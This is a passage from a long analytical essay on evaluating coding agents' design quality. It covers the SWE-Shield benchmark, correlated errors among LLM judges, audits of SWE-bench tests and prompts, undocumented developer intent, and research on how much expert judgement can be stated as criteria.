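Weighting these figures by the number of issues gives 48%. Issues with very few constraints would raise this further, perhaps above 50%, because they gain more than the issues with many constraints lose.

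The independence assumption matters more. Some patches are probably hard to judge on every constraint, in which case errors cluster on those patches and more of the others have no errors. The share of issues with all labels correct could range from about 31%, if errors were spread as widely as possible, to 80.8%, if they clustered completely.

The calculation also assumes that the experts are correct and that 80.8% is a rate per constraint. Yu and colleagues sampled patches but don't specify whether they counted patches or individual labels. If 80.8% is the share of patches with no wrong labels, the accuracy per constraint would be about 94%, and the 80.8% would already include the compounding of errors across constraints.

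Wrong labels affect some patches more than others. A patch that violates two constraints still counts as a violation if the judges miss one, but a fully compliant patch no longer counts toward DSR if they report a single false violation. If they made this mistake for 10% of satisfied constraints, independently, about 32% of compliant patches with 3.6 applicable constraints would be labeled violations (1 − 0.9^3.6). Yu and colleagues report violation rates of around 40%. They don't break down the judges' errors by label, so readers can't tell how much of this could be false alarms.

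Caban offers a more general model of how errors compound. It gives each of three layers of an evaluation a validity between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

```
V_total ≤ V1 × V2 × V3
```

V1 is how well the tasks represent the construct, V2 is how closely simulated users resemble real ones, and V3 is how well the judge agrees with an independent human reference. An evaluation that loses 30% of its validity at V1, 20% at V2 and 25% at V3 keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. SWE-Shield has no simulated users, so its V2 would be 1, and its V3 would be about 0.71 at best. Its V1 is unknown. The experts who accepted 90.4% of the sampled constraints judged whether each one was valid, not whether the whole set represents good design.

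The formula is a rough guide that assumes the layers fail independently, and Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a proved theorem. If two layers each spoil 20% of the items, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. But if both layers spoil the same items, 80% survive, so the limit is too low. Caban worries about the opposite case, in which models from one provider work at every layer and their shared biases make each layer look better than it is. SWE-Shield is somewhat exposed to this problem because language models extract the constraints, write many of the conditions and judge the patches.

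### Judges that make the same mistakes

Voting helps to the extent that judges make different mistakes. On a yes-or-no question, three independent judges who are each right 80% of the time would reach about 90% by majority vote. Recent studies have found much smaller gains.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked three leading models from different companies which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known answers. The models were right 92% of the time on average. Independent judges of that quality would reach 98% by voting, but these reached 93.3%. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, which a standard formula converts into an effective number of judges:

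```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4
```

On a second set of pairs, about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average judge (71%).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used a task closer in form to SWE-Shield's. Nine models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so unanimous answers may be more reliable on clearer questions.

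Choosing models from different companies doesn't seem to solve the problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that mixing model families under a shared prompt did not make their errors independent.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on the other side in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* They tested judges on single yes-or-no criteria and found that the errors of three top models overlapped by only 20.6% in coding tasks, which they take as a sign that the models fail in distinct ways. But some overlap arises by chance. If the figure means the share of two judges' combined errors that both made, independent judges with error rates of about 13% would overlap by roughly 7%. The observed overlap is about three times that, which suggests that the judges' errors are not independent, though they are less dependent than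 Hossain and colleagues found.

For SWE-Shield, shared errors mainly weaken the 95.25% agreement between judges as evidence of accuracy, because judges that make the same mistake still agree with each other. The 80.8% already reflects these errors because it compares the final vote with human opinion.

### How well judges do against experts

The coding part of the benchmark by Peng and colleagues contains 843 cases, each pairing a criterion with a full record of an agent's work. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 89.4, compared with 90.5 for the human reference. Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common answer. On criteria about system and project rules, the best score was 89.0.

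This is encouraging, but the test conditions were favourable. People wrote the criteria, and Peng and colleagues removed those that were ambiguous or depended on subjective preferences. In SWE-Shield, language models write the constraints, and many apply only under certain conditions. One of the top judges, GPT-5.4, tended to treat optional or untriggered conditions as requirements. In SWE-Shield, that mistake would turn Neutral labels into Violated ones. Judges also accepted partial evidence as full compliance, which would produce false Satisfied labels. SWE-Shield avoids one source of error by judging each constraint separately. Every model Peng and colleagues tested lost accuracy on coding tasks when it had to check four or five criteria at once.

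*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (Su, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to SWE-Shield. The study used 980 files in which developers of 109 projects had recorded their decisions about the structure of their software. One model judged whether the code complied with each decision, and three others checked its reasoning. The best models were more than 90% accurate on the cases that experts reviewed, although all four were small by 2026 standards. Accuracy was lower for implicit decisions and for those that depended on how an organisation deploys its software, which a judge that sees only code can't check.

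Judges do less well when the question is broader than a single rule. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) had a model count problems in 100 patches on 18 dimensions of code quality, and compared its counts with those of two researchers, each with more than eight years of Java experience. The correlations ranged from 0.395 to 0.684, so the model's counts and the researchers' shared between 16% and 47% of their variance. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that developers and judges differ systematically in what they prefer in code, including on well-established dimensions of quality.

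Human experts also disagree with one another, which limits the score a judge could reasonably get. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared a panel of three models with three financial analysts on 4,052 items. On average, a model and an analyst agreed on 84.8% of the items, while two analysts agreed on 81.1%. In medicine, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) found that rubrics written by a model initially matched clinicians' rankings less well than clinicians matched one another, but did as well in later experiments. If two maintainers would agree on only 82% of SWE-Shield's labels, the judges' 80.8% is close to the best result possible, but if they would agree on 95%, the judges could still improve substantially.

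An AI judge may give the same wrong verdict every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, one judge gave the same verdict in all five runs for 99.2% of the items. The benchmark's developers separately compared the verdicts with those of human graders to check their accuracy. The wording of the prompt can also shift verdicts. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) asked models to pick the better of two pieces of code. Adding a distraction to the prompt lowered one judge's accuracy on software tests from 77.46% to 62.51%, although the code stayed the same.

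Another way to check a judge is to give it work that people have already accepted. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) have a judge score each patch three times for clarity, design and fit. They admit a task to their benchmark only if its reference patch passes the same assessment. This catches criteria that are too harsh, but it also discards tasks where the original developer wrote poor code.

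### Letting a program check the rules

Some design rules don't need an AI judge. A short static checker, which inspects code without running it, can list the errors that Django's `lock()` method catches and enforce the rule that it should catch only `BlockingIOError`. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) notes that developers already use tools such as ArchUnit to enforce architectural rules through automated tests. Yu and colleagues suggest that static checkers and formal verification could complement their judges. Formal verification, which proves that a program has a stated property, might show that two simultaneous uploads can never overwrite each other, whatever order their steps happen in.

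A static checker gives the same answer every time, and a maintainer can read it to see why, but someone has to turn the rule into a program first. Ghimire and Damian tried this with rules about which parts of a project may use which other parts, which are unusually easy to check. They found 357 sentences containing such rules in the instruction files that projects write for coding agents, but only 176 could be checked against the code. A language model translated these into a structured form, and an ordinary program looked for violations. The program flagged 51 rules as broken from the day they were written, but in 15 of those cases it had checked the wrong rule, because the structured version didn't match the original sentence or missed an exception.

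Existing tools don't cover project-specific rules by default. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 defects in changes to ten open-source projects. Nine free static-analysis tools together found 8 of them, and a commercial checker from Wynter's own company found all 31. The free tools ran without custom rules, so their result shows how much work remains for whoever writes the rules, but not how many defects the tools could find with them.

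Language models may reduce that work. *KNighter* (2025) uses them to write static checkers based on past bug fixes, and *How Far Can LLMs Go in Generating Android Lint Checks* (2026) tests whether they can write a check from a plain description of a rule. People can then inspect and correct the model's interpretation once, as a program, instead of relying on a new judgement for every patch.

*TellOnce* (2026), a system that learns rules from a programmer's corrections, combines the two approaches. It uses programs for rules that they can compute and a language model for rules that need interpretation. It doesn't enforce rules that remain ambiguous. A benchmark could do the same and report the two sets of results separately. The scores from programs would be more reliable, but using only those scores would leave out much of what reviewers mean by design. The language model would mostly judge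 rules that depend on context, where Su and colleagues found judges least accurate.

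## What is lost when the reasons for a decision were never written down?

A judge or a static checker can only apply recorded rules, and much of the thinking behind a design is never written down. Some of it is undocumented intent, meaning reasons or requirements that people could have recorded but didn't. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use in judging but can't fully put into words. Yu and colleagues group the two together when they warn that SWE-Shield may miss "tacit or undocumented decisions". Undocumented intent is easier to recover, because a maintainer who never explained why Django avoids `distinct()` could still do so if asked.

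It is hard to tell which alternatives a rule allows without knowing the reason for it. Suppose the only surviving record of Django's decision were "use `Exists()`, not `distinct()`". A programmer could also avoid duplicates by collecting the IDs of all matching users and then fetching the users with those IDs. This patch doesn't follow the rule's wording, but it serves the rule's purpose because the database never has to compare whole rows. A judge that knew the reason could accept the patch, but one that had only the rule might well report a violation.

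### Where the reasons end up

In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) traced the reasons for 63 code changes in five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change. Developers more often explained why the change was needed, and what alternatives they had considered, in issues and pull requests. No single type of record consistently contained all of this information.

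A message in the networking library OkHttp read "Dropping ALPN support" but gave no reason. ALPN helps a program and a server agree on a protocol. A code comment mentioned a bug in Android 4.4, and two issue threads described the resulting crashes and some possible workarounds. SWE-Shield, which reads only code review threads, would miss all of this.

Sun and colleagues also built a tool that searches all these records. It found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only about half of the sentences it selected were relevant. The tool can gather scattered reasons but can't recover ones that nobody wrote down, and Sun and colleagues note that developers often share their reasons only in passing. Their sample probably understates the loss, because they chose changes that were more likely to have a recorded explanation. *Automated Extraction and Analysis of Developer's Rationale in Open Source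 Software* (2025) calls the problem "design evaporation".

### Which rules reviewers write down

Reviewers mostly state a rule when a contributor breaks it, so review comments are a biased sample of a project's rules. A simple model shows how large the bias could be. Let n be the number of pull requests where a rule matters, b the share of them that break it, and r the share of those breaches that a reviewer mentions in writing. If pull requests are independent, the chance that the rule appears in the record at least once is

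```
P(recorded) = 1 − (1 − b × r)^n
```

SWE-Shield reads 21 pull requests for each issue. If contributors break a rule in 30% of them and reviewers mention every breach, the rule has a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once. If contributors break it in only 1%, the chance is 19%. If reviewers mention only half of the breaches, the chances fall to 97% and 10%. Combining pull requests from many issues raises both chances, but a rarely broken rule remains less likely to appear.

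That rule may be the more important one. Contributors may follow it so reliably because they all know that breaking it causes serious trouble. An AI agent without their background might break it, and the benchmark would have no constraint to detect the mistake.

Some of these shared assumptions appear outside code review. In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in contribution guides and existing code. The guide for Jinja, a Python library for generating text from templates, requires a changelog entry for every code change. An agent given a Jinja task passed all 171 functional checks and updated the documentation, but left out the changelog entry, which the task description hadn't mentioned.

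Rules inferred from code have a different weakness, because a pattern doesn't show where it stops applying. He and colleagues noticed that several Jinja functions return a special "undefined" value when given an empty list. This rule holds only for functions that pick one item from the list, such as `first` and `max`, although it looked like a rule for all functions that reduce a list to a single value. For an empty list, `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty string, which are both sensible results. In a sample of the rules their system produced, 86% were correct.

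Reviewers' habits also affect what gets recorded. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for AI agents. Among files with rules about code review, 7.0% contain instructions to check style and 7.7% contain instructions not to nitpick it. The same style lapse could draw a comment in one project and no comment in another. A benchmark built from comments would then record a rule for the first project but not the second, even if both teams preferred the same style.

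Old comments also remain online after a project's developers change their minds. A program that read only the first discussion of `distinct()`, before Django reverted it, would record the rejected solution as the approved one. OkHttp's developers discussed workarounds that would be needed only until a permanent fix for Android became widely available. SWE-Shield's adoption check covers only the pull request, so it can't detect a later reversal.

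Yu and colleagues report that some patches approved by developers don't fully comply with the relevant constraints. They treat this as a weakness of the patches, and sometimes it probably is. But a rule may also have lapsed by the time of the patch, or it may have an unwritten exception that everyone on the project knew.

### When one accepted solution becomes the standard

SWE-Shield uses an issue's reference patch to find the constraints for that issue. A merge shows that the maintainers found one solution acceptable, but they might have accepted others. Constraints with several options partly allow for this, but they can only list alternatives that someone discussed. The more closely a constraint follows the merged solution, the more the score measures resemblance to that solution instead of good design.

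Tests taken from pull requests have the same problem. In one task from SWE-bench Verified, Django crashes when someone enters an extremely large year in a date form. The issue asks for the crash to stop but doesn't specify what the form should return. The hidden test requires exactly `"0-0-0"`. An agent could reasonably return the values the user entered, as Django already does for other invalid dates, and fail the test.

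Aggarwal and Hu (2026) use this example in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* to explain what they call overspecified tests. They asked two language models whether every reasonable fix would pass a task's tests. The models flagged 89% of the tasks that earlier human audits had found overspecified, but only 4% of the tasks known to be fine. Across the full benchmarks, they flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35%). The 30 best agents on Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

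Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the test requirements that the issues had left open. When they retested 2,186 failed patches, 61% passed. As a control, they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. The difference suggests that many of the original failures were unfair. It doesn't prove that the 61% were correct, because a loosened test can let a faulty patch through. Most of the passes in the control came from five tasks, and in four of these the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected missed a related case.

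### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI had found similar faults in its February 2026 audit of Verified. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the task description didn't mention. For example, one pull request in the mathematics library SymPy fixed three separate issues, but the task description covered only one. Agents often fixed that issue correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

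Unstated requirements can also reward memorisation. Another task required a new `edit_only` parameter, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that understood the problem equally well but hadn't seen those notes would have been at a disadvantage.

The later audit of SWE-Bench Pro appeared in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* on July 8, 2026, a date confirmed by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. An automated filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts to solve them, and identified 286 that might be broken. Two separate reviews followed:

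- AI agents investigated each of the 286 tasks several times, with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This pipeline flagged 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They formed their own view from the description, the tests and the reference patch before they saw the pipeline's analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

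The figure of roughly 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation is based on these two results. The engineers reviewed only the tasks the filter had selected, so neither result includes faults the filter missed.

The faults fell into four main categories. Overly strict tests accept only one solution when several would work. Underspecified prompts omit a requirement that the tests enforce and that a programmer couldn't reasonably infer. Misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour. Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested change.

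Strict tests and underspecified prompts both penalise a model for not guessing what someone else had in mind. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a task that involves listing the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, agents used its folder name, `Sample.app`. The hidden test expected `Sample`, but the instructions didn't mention removing the ending. No agent solved the task in Dan and colleagues' tests before the repair. After they added the missing requirement, all five systems they tested solved it.

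Low-coverage tests have the opposite effect, because they let incomplete work pass. One Pro task requires a cache, which stores data for quick retrieval. The tests checked only how the cache handled errors, so a version that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Low coverage was the label OpenAI's engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. People may notice missing checks more readily, or they may have a broader idea of what the task required.

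Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, measured this problem on Verified by writing stronger tests. These rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041) and lowered the average agent's score by 14.56 percentage points. Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead. If every patch that passed their loosened tests were correct, the scores of the same benchmark's top 30 agents would rise by between 6.6 and 12 points. Some tasks can therefore inflate an agent's pass rate while others lower it, and the two errors needn't cancel out.

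A stronger test can be hard to tell from an overspecified one. In one SWE-ABS example, Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch first converts the password to text, but 25 agents' patches don't. Those patches passed the original tests, which used only text passwords, and fail a new test that uses a number as the password. The conversion suggests that Django's developers wanted to support such passwords, but the issue, as SWE-ABS summarises it, didn't include that requirement. If the developers had recorded their reason for the conversion, it would be easier to tell whether the new test catches a bug or enforces a detail of one solution.

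These findings matter for SWE-Shield because the larger of its two variants draws on SWE-Bench Pro, which supplies 259 of its 495 issues. If the audit's 30% applied to them, about 78 would be broken. Unlike faulty tests, faulty prompts can affect the design score, because an agent that misunderstands the task may change different parts of the code, where different constraints apply. More carefully written tasks can have the same problem. *TestJack* (2026) found underspecified prompts in 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark.

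### Agents that don't know what they are missing

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how much unwritten conventions matter for AI agents. Their agent initially solved 19.1% of tasks from specialised software projects. Giving it the source code of every function that the correct solution depends on raised its success rate only to about 23%, which suggests that finding the right code was not its only problem. Adding the agent's own summaries of how those functions worked brought a relative improvement of 4.8%.

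One task asked for a function that sets up a document search system, which turns documents and users' questions into lists of numbers and compares them. This project first inserts each question into a standard template, so documents need the same template for the comparison to work properly. Nothing in the code stated this requirement, and the agent didn't meet it. The agent also failed to register its language model in a shared directory where other parts of the program look for it. Its code ran without an error but failed every test. The agent's record of its work didn't show that it had noticed a gap or looked for the missing information.

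Jiang and colleagues call this tacit knowledge, but their system turns it into written notes, so it fits the definition of undocumented intent. The system removes the contents of existing functions and has an agent rewrite them. It then compares the behaviour of the new and original functions and records what the agent got wrong. When an agent later opens related code, the system shows it the relevant notes. With these notes, the agent solved 32.1% of the tasks, while the best competing method solved 27.5%.

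The result is good evidence that agents fail because they lack conventions that people could have written down, but weaker evidence that the notes capture what the developers intended. The system treats existing behaviour as correct, so it may record an accident or an old bug as a convention. Two engineers rated a sample of notes at 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness, but only 3.62 for how well readers could trace the supporting evidence.

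In a related experiment, Yu and colleagues gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. The violation rate fell from 37.15% to 30.80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.92% to 35.27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Missing information therefore explains some of the violations, but apparently not most. The rest may come from agents that couldn't apply a rule correctly, or from judges that reported nonexistent violations.

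A benchmark should penalise an agent for breaking an unwritten rule only if the agent could have discovered the rule. Good programmers infer many conventions from the surrounding code. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent, treats respect for "unstated constraints" as part of the skill it is meant to measure. But if nothing available to the agent reveals the rule, the resulting differences in score reflect luck or memory and are therefore construct-irrelevant variance.

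OpenAI gave its investigating agents access to each project's code so that they could check whether nearby files settled an ambiguity. Aggarwal and Hu's judges saw only the task description and the tests, so some of the requirements they flagged may have been discoverable in the code. The criteria that Yu and colleagues report for SWE-Shield's annotators don't include whether an agent could have found the constraint, so a low design score may reflect both poor inference and a lack of access to old conversations.

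### Recovering the missing intent

The most direct remedy is to ask the maintainers. They can explain why they chose a solution, which alternatives they would have accepted, and which objections would have blocked a merge. FrontierCode does this by having open-source maintainers write its grading criteria. A patch that fails a blocking criterion receives zero, while the other criteria contribute to a weighted score. The blocking criteria and weights show how serious each failure is, which is information that SWE-Shield lacks.

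Maintainers have little spare time to answer questions about old decisions. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes an "institutional knowledge tax" on senior engineers, who repeatedly have to supply context that newcomers and AI agents can't infer. Engineers at Yahoo, where Bakal works, estimated that 87 written guides for agents saved each of them an average of 2.6 hours a week. A company can recover the time it spends writing such guides, but a volunteer who answers questions about a benchmark gets much less in return. Maintainers may also misremember a decision made years ago, or justify it with reasons they thought of later.

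Projects could record more of their intent as they go. Many already do, and *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* found at least one rule in 98.2% of the sets of agent instructions it examined. But more instructions don't necessarily produce better work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, instruction files written by developers slightly increased agents' success, files written by language models slightly reduced it, and costs rose by about 20%. Bakal reports that the same study found a reduction in success for both kinds of file.

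A benchmark could also let models ask questions before they write code. In the Mac task, "Should I keep the `.app` ending?" would have been enough. Allowing questions would be closer to ordinary programming than giving a single description, since contributors and maintainers normally settle such details in conversation. But it helps most when the agent can detect the ambiguity, and the agent in Jiang and colleagues' example didn't do so, so it would have had no reason to ask.

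If a benchmark lets agents ask about the missing reasons, someone has to answer them. Human experts are expensive and may give different answers to the same question. A language model would be cheaper, but if it knew only the reference patch, it might invent reasons or steer every agent towards that solution. Agents that asked different questions would also get different information, so the benchmark would measure skill at asking questions as well as skill at design. Its developers would have to decide whether to report the two separately.

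Another option is to repair existing tasks by adding the missing requirements. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in Pro, including 141 where the tests had enforced an unstated requirement. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks that the final audits had flagged, about two hours each. A revised instruction was accepted only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, could use the new text alone to write a solution that passed the hidden tests.

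This is a strong check that the instructions are sufficient, but it changes what the benchmark measures, because an agent no longer has to work out the requirements that the engineers added. The best system solved 99.4% of the repaired tasks, although better grading software and newer models also contributed to this result. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference patch was written, because stating the requirement would have given away the solution. The same problem would arise for many of SWE-Shield's constraints, because the benchmark is meant to assess the choice of solution.

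OpenAI favours commissioning new tasks from experienced developers. These developers could record each task's purpose, the acceptable alternatives and the reasons for each criterion before any model attempts it. Keeping the tasks private would also reduce the risk of memorisation. OpenAI acknowledges that writing tasks privately and having trained reviewers grade the solutions is "resource-intensive".

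The expense tends to keep such benchmarks small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of only ten tasks, based on private code licensed from companies that each have their own conventions. The leading system scores 38.8%, and with so few tasks the standard error could be as high as 15 percentage points, however many times the system attempts each one. Licensing the code also doesn't recover the reasons behind it, so the benchmark's developers would still need to ask the engineers who wrote it.

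## How much of expert judgement can be stated as criteria?

Experienced engineers can explain a good deal of their judgement, but perhaps not all of it. A reviewer may be sure that a patch is clumsy and still struggle to say why. If judgements like this make up much of what people mean by good design, a benchmark based on written rules will miss part of it, even if its developers interview the maintainers carefully.

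### Tacit knowledge

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) observed that people can recognize a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how they do it. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can make out the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can show them examples, but each student has to discover what to look for.

Polanyi also described a 1949 experiment in which Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants soon showed signs of expecting a shock when they saw those syllables, but when questioned, they couldn't say which syllables came before the shocks.

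Written rules don't remove the need for tacit knowledge. A cyclist who starts to tip over must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of tilt. Learning this formula doesn't teach anyone to ride. Polanyi concluded that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because people need tacit knowledge to understand and apply any rule.

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Collins defends the division of tacit knowledge into three kinds from his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He thinks that people could in principle state two of them. Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated for incidental reasons, such as an expert keeping a secret or not realising what a learner needs to know. Much undocumented intent in software is of this kind. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle.

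Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and Collins doesn't expect gradual progress from present knowledge to make it explicit. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge how much a finished product may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard is collective. Developers on a software project may have similar collective knowledge of how much extra complexity a small gain in speed justifies. New contributors would learn it by taking part in reviews, and it could shift as the project changes.

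### Three ways to predict a judgement

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tried to measure how much of people's judgement can be captured by stated criteria. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including software, mathematics, peer review and fiction, and 317 million existing human judgements of them. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals such as likes and follows.

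The texts form 42 prediction tasks. In some, the goal is to predict whether a gatekeeper accepted a text, for example whether a maintainer merged a patch. In others, it is to predict whether experts selected a text from a pool or whether a community voted for it. The main results cover the 28 tasks that have all three of these predictors:

- **V** uses only programs. For a patch, they might count the tests that it fixes or breaks. For a story, one program meant to measure plot structure uses the length, the number of paragraphs, and the density of words ending in "-ed" or "-ing".
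- **VA** adds written criteria. An LLM judge reads the text and decides whether it meets each criterion fully, partly or not at all. One criterion for stories is that they read aloud without stumbles. Another model learns how to combine the scores to predict people's judgements.
- **VAT**, the full model, learns directly from the texts and the judgements. It is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody has to tell it what to look for. Spangher and colleagues train one version on the text alone and one that also uses the criteria, and report the better result.

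In theory, VA should do at least as well as V, because a program is a special kind of written statement. VAT should do at least as well as VA, because criteria can't contain more information than the examples they summarise. In practice, this order sometimes doesn't hold because the models are imperfect.

The predictors are scored by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example, such as a popular story, above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The gaps are then

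```
verifiability gap  = AUC(VA) − AUC(V)
articulability gap = AUC(VAT) − AUC(VA)
relative gap       = (AUC(VAT) − AUC(VA)) / (AUC(VAT) − 0.5)
```

The denominator of the relative gap is the part of people's judgement that the full model can predict. Spangher and colleagues call this shared preference. It excludes noise and purely personal taste, but also any shared standard that the full model did not learn.

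Take stories from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote on the results. V has an AUC of 0.609, VA reaches 0.665, and the full model reaches 0.792:

```
verifiability gap  = 0.665 − 0.609 = 0.056
articulability gap = 0.792 − 0.665 = 0.127
relative gap       = 0.127 / 0.292 = 43%
```

Programs therefore capture about 37% of the shared preference, written criteria add another 19%, and roughly 43% remains.

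### Software, peer review and fiction

The same calculation gives these results for other tasks:

| What the models predict | AUC, stated criteria (VA) | AUC, full model | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty for an answer on Stack Overflow | 0.787 | 0.811 | 8% |
| Votes for an answer on Stack Overflow | 0.710 | 0.728 | 8% |
| Accepted answer on Stack Overflow | 0.733 | 0.764 | 12% |
| Merged pull request on GitHub | 0.638 | 0.692 | 28% |
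| Research paper chosen for a talk or spotlight | 0.589 | 0.639 | 36% |
| Research paper accepted | 0.668 | 0.777 | 39% |
| Research paper's citations | 0.724 | 0.888 | 42% |
| Story upvotes | 0.665 | 0.792 | 43% |

Programmers answer each other's questions on Stack Overflow, and a bounty is a reward for a good answer. On these tasks, stated criteria capture nearly everything the full model captures. A fifth software task, which compares solutions to competition problems against the official approach, shows almost no gap between the two.

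The 28% for merged pull requests is the figure closest to SWE-Shield's subject, but it is also the weakest of the software results. Spangher and colleagues call it provisional because they trained this task's model with a different method, and its input limit cut off much of the typical code change. The percentage also makes the gap sound larger than it is, since the full model's AUC is only 0.054 higher than that of the stated criteria, compared with 0.127 higher for stories.

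The strongest criteria for merged pull requests concern presentation as much as design. They include whether the message explains what changed and why, whether it links to relevant issues, and whether the change has a single purpose. A badly designed patch could meet all three of these criteria.

Stated criteria can sometimes capture judgements of fiction. For Wigleaf's Top 50, an annual list of very short stories chosen by a guest editor, the full model did no better than the criteria. The gap for humour was also smaller than Spangher and colleagues expected, as criteria captured about 85% of the shared preference in votes on jokes.

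### Criteria that nobody had found yet

A gap may just mean that the search for criteria stopped too soon. Language models proposed most of the criteria from labelled examples, including some that the existing criteria had misclassified. For story upvotes, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, though the gains levelled off towards the end.

To estimate what remained, Spangher and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If a new sample contains mostly familiar species, the list is probably close to complete. Here the species are criteria. Let G be the rise in AUC that the search achieved, and μ the share of proposals in the last round that were new. The estimated limit on what further searching could add is

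```
G × μ / (1 − μ) = 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633 = 0.009
```

for story upvotes. That would raise the stated criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The formula assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. Spangher and colleagues tested the formula by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 different points and comparing the estimated limit with what the searches later found. Their appendix shows that the limit held in 18 of the 30 cases, although a footnote in the main text reports that it held in all of them. It held more often from the third round onwards, in 13 of 16 cases.

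Three other published search methods found further criteria for story upvotes. Adding them raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.703, a gain of 0.038, more than four times the maximum estimated by capture-recapture. The gain from the extra criteria exceeded the estimate on most of the 13 tasks where a comparison was possible. Capture-recapture therefore estimates what one search would find if it continued, but is a much weaker guide to what other people or methods might find.

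Spangher and colleagues therefore use a higher ceiling that includes the extra criteria and the capture-recapture allowance. This reduces the average relative gap across the 13 tasks from 38% to 21%, so a substantial part of what first seemed impossible to state as criteria could be stated but had not been. For stories, the ceiling is 0.712 and the relative gap falls to 27%.

The software results are less settled. Merged pull requests have no capture-recapture estimate because Spangher and colleagues didn't run the search it requires. They later ran one for Stack Overflow bounties, which raised the AUC by 0.024. That is as much as the entire gap in the table, though the two figures may come from different samples. For accepted answers, the search added only 0.004 and the estimated remainder was 0.008, so most of the 0.031 gap remains.

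Spangher and colleagues included criteria from existing professional guidance, but no expert wrote criteria for the study, and nobody wrote the programs by hand. A maintainer who knew a project well might state a criterion that neither the guidance nor the language models contained. The ceiling applies to criteria that an automated search can assemble, and SWE-Shield obtained its constraints in the same way.

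Combining the existing criteria in better ways doesn't seem to close the gap. Spangher and colleagues tried several kinds of model and got similar results. When they tried to reconstruct the full model's story rankings from the criteria, the correlation was only 0.56. The part they couldn't reconstruct contains information about readers' votes, since adding it raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773.

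### Features that predict votes but aren't quality

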